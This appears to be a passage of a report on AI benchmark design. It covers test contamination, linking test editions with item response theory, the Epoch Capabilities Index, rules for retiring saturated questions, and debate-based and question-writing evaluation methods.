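| Yearly school mathematics contests, reused for AI | Every year | Until the contest | No | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Occasionally | Mostly | No | Mostly not |
| Fixed public benchmark | No | No | No | From the start |

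A common date matters because a model released six months after the questions are published may have trained on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read it. Publishing each edition after use would at least let outsiders check it later. Private questions can also be exposed during testing, because testers have to send them to a company's servers to test a model they can't download.

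There is limited evidence that replacing questions or keeping them secret removes inflated scores. Akhtar and colleagues' comparison included too few private benchmarks to settle the question. Artificial Analysis gave private material more weight as a precaution, so its weighting doesn't show how inflated the public scores were.

The mathematics contests show that new questions alone don't prevent saturation. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok 3, a model from xAI, scored 93.3% on the 2025 edition of AIME as soon as it came out. The problems were new, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. They were too easy for the model because they were written for school pupils. A yearly test for AI needs harder questions each year as well as new ones, so its scores can't be compared directly with the previous year's.

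### Putting two editions on one scale

If some models take both editions, testers can use their scores to work out how much harder the new one is. Suppose a model's score on a whole edition follows the IRT curve with a slope of 1, and set the old edition's difficulty at 0.

| Model | Old edition | New edition | Ability on the shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
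| C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

The old edition gives A an ability of 1 and B an ability of 2. A's 12% on the new edition puts it two units below that edition's difficulty, and B's 27% puts it one unit below, so the difficulty must be 3. C's 73% puts it one unit above, which gives C an ability of 4. C would have scored about 98% on the old edition. With only one shared model, testers would have to assume the slope of the new curve. Even with two, a little luck in either score shifts the whole conversion between editions, so it is better to use many.

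Exam boards usually link editions through shared questions instead. Suppose both editions share a group of questions with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1. If this year's models get 62% of them right, their typical ability is about 2.5. If the shared questions leak and the models get 82% right instead, their ability appears to be 3.5, even though it hasn't changed. Every new question they attempted then looks one unit harder than it is.

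If only a few shared questions leak, models' scores on them will rise faster than on the other shared questions, and testers can stop using the leaked ones to link editions. But if all the shared questions leak together, testers can't tell the resulting gains from real improvement, so these questions have to stay secret when the rest of the edition comes out.

Shared models avoid this problem, because a model whose weights haven't changed since 2025 can't have learned a question written in 2026. Downloadable models are the safest choice, since providers can retire hosted ones. Marro and colleagues had to leave one of their eight models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, out of a follow-up experiment because it was already deprecated. The old models must also solve some of the new questions. If they all score zero, their scores will show that the new edition is harder but not by how much.

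### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links whole benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which fits a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, much as in the example above. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but the overlaps were enough to connect models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

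The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues checked the fitted capabilities against METR's time horizons, which come from a different set of tasks. A linear fit on capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a more convenient scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the ends of a benchmark's range are weak evidence of a model's level.

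This also explains the index's main weakness at the frontier. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so there is little data for estimating how hard those benchmarks are, and Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates their difficulty. A single number also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

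The fit uses only scores, so it can't detect contamination. If newer models have trained on an old benchmark, the fit will rate them too highly or treat the benchmark as easier than it was. A leak of one benchmark out of 41 should have a limited effect, but training on many of the public ones would look like progress. The index's agreement with METR's separate tasks is some reassurance that it doesn't mainly measure contamination.

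### When to retire a question

The definition of saturation from item response theory, rearranged, gives a rule for retirement. If δ is the smallest gap in ability that testers need to detect, they should replace questions once the total information at the ability of the best current models falls below

(2.33 / δ)²

For a gap of 0.5, the test needs 21.7 units. The next table applies the rule to 100 questions, each with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1.

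| Ability of the best models | Their score | Total information | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 100 | Keep |
| 2.0 | 88% | 42 | Keep |
| 2.4 | 94% | 21.6 | Start replacing |
| 3.0 | 98% | 7 | Overdue |

Testers can keep some of the old questions. For a model with an ability of 3, replacing 16 of the 100 questions with new ones of difficulty 3 and the same discrimination would bring the total back to 21.9. In practice, testers would need to replace more than 16, because writers can't hit a target difficulty every time.

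Testers should remove questions far below the best models' ability, because these provide little information. A question that no model has solved also provides little information now, but it will provide more as models improve, so testers should keep it if experts have confirmed the answer. Testers should immediately remove leaked questions, however informative they look, and faulty questions they can't repair. They can still use retired questions to check that new models haven't got worse at old skills.

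Since a new edition takes months to write, testers need to start before the old one saturates. The slope of a benchmark's curve, which shows how quickly scores rise with model capability, helps them plan. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI's curve is much steeper. By Epoch AI's formula, the expected score passes 90% at a capability index of about 156 on ARC-AGI and about 173 on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models near its difficulty, but it saturates much sooner as models improve.

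### When writers can't keep up

All of this assumes somebody can write questions of difficulty 3. Marro and colleagues argue that people are losing this ability, and call the result the post-comprehension regime. In this regime, experts can no longer reliably write questions that the best models fail, confirm the official answers, or judge a long solution as a whole. They also can't tell whether models fail a question because it is hard or because it is badly posed.

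Forty-nine mathematicians wrote the 100 research-level Leipzig mathematics questions, and within months GPT-6 Astra had solved 91 of them. The supply of such experts is limited, and each new round of questions needs rarer expertise than the last. Marro and colleagues argue that making questions longer or more complicated doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to add ambiguity faster than difficulty.

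But hard questions are easy to write if nobody has to know the answers. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 open problems, for example, of which GPT-6 Astra solved only two. The ability to check answers becomes scarce instead, though some tasks remain easy to check. A computer can measure how fast a program runs or score an entry in an optimisation contest, however the model produced it. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof, can check answers in much of mathematics. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what the question asked, and many tasks can't be stated formally at all. The objection is therefore strongest for long, informal answers in specialised subjects.

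### Letting models write and challenge the questions

For such cases, Marro and colleagues propose that people stop certifying whole answers and judge only specific claims of error. Even someone who can't verify a 50-page proof may be able to see that one step doesn't follow. The method works like this:

1. One model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for errors in the answer and flaws in the question. A single upheld objection removes the question.
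3. A second model answers the question, and the author either accepts the answer or points to a specific error.
4. If the author objects, the two models debate the point and the remaining models vote. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decide.

An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. The results then go into a version of item response theory with equal discriminations, in which a question's difficulty is the usual difficulty of its author's questions plus an adjustment for that question. Each model gets one score for answering questions and another for writing them.

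In the experiment, eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer each question. Of the 2,464 pairs of question and answering model, 1,897 involved a question that remained after the second step. The scores predicted 92% of held-out results, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The models' ranking also correlated with their rankings on three mathematics contests, at 0.82 to 0.85.

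Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because four of the eight models scored 20% or less on AIME 2025 and the other four scored 89% or more. Even random ordering within each group would give an expected rank correlation of 0.76, as long as the groups themselves were separated correctly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can rank leading models against each other, as a replacement for saturated benchmarks must.

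People had very little influence on the results. Authors accepted the answer in 1,201 of the 1,897 cases (63%), and no one else checked those. Most disputes ended in a unanimous vote of the models, and only 44 disputed answers reached a human judge. Marro and colleagues report that the ranking hardly changed when even weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges, but the judges had made too few decisions for this to change the ranking much.

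The method keeps an independent standard for rejecting answers, at least when people can check the alleged error themselves, but has none for accepting them. Marro and colleagues looked for accepted answers that contradicted each other, since at least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall and in at most 0.4% of pairs from the four strongest models. This is encouraging, but two strong models that share a misconception will agree with each other, and GPT-5.4 may share it too.

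The experiment also didn't reach superhuman evaluation, the regime it was designed for. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study this regime directly and use weak judges as a substitute. One sample question, from Claude Opus 4.5, asks for the singular points and genus of a plane curve, which a specialist can work out.

### Writing questions of a set difficulty

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write questions. One model, the asker, must write a mathematics question that exactly one of two other models, the solvers, answers correctly. It can first try out four questions on the solvers and see summaries of their replies. In one session, both solvers correctly answered questions about remainders and expected values, but the weaker one miscounted the strings that avoid a certain pair of letters. The asker's final question was how many six-letter sequences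 of A, B, C and D never contain "AB". The stronger solver correctly answered 2,911, and the weaker one answered 2,397.

Each asker faced all 190 pairs from a pool of 20 solvers, ten times per pair.

| Asker | Exactly one solver right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

Trying out questions on solvers helped a great deal, just as live feedback helps human adversarial writers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 questions without seeing any solver's replies, they separated only 16.3% of pairs, and most of the rest were too easy.

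However, the score can reward luck. If two equally able solvers each have an even chance of answering a question correctly, exactly one of them will be right half the time. An asker that achieved this for every pair would outscore Gemini 3.1 Pro without showing that either solver was better. Luck seems to matter little when the solvers differ a lot. In clearly separated pairs, the weaker solver was the one that answered correctly in only 9 of 288 successful sessions. Wins were often split more evenly between similar solvers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded least often when both solvers were strong. A benchmark for leading models needs questions for those pairs. Testers who want to rank models with these questions should therefore run each solver several times and keep only the questions that one solver consistently gets right more often.

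Ask-E also uses a model to decide which answers are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers the final question three times, and its answer becomes the official one if all three agree. Pratt and colleagues say that nothing the asker writes is checked for correctness. They regraded every session with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and no asker's score moved by more than 0.6 points. That suggests the results don't depend on one company's model. Most of the official answers are probably right, since the solvers are much weaker than either grader. The asker can even be stronger than the grader, because the grader only has to be as capable as the solvers. But once the solvers are the best models available, there is no stronger model to grade them, and the only check left is whether graders agree with each other.

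Outside checks would help both methods. In the debate method, testers could plant answers with known errors and count how many the critics miss. If 30% of ordinary answers are wrong and the critics miss 10% of those, about 4% of the accepted answers will be wrong. In Ask-E, testers could favour questions that a computer can settle without a language model. For example, a short program can list all 4,096 six-letter sequences of A, B, C and D and count those without "AB".
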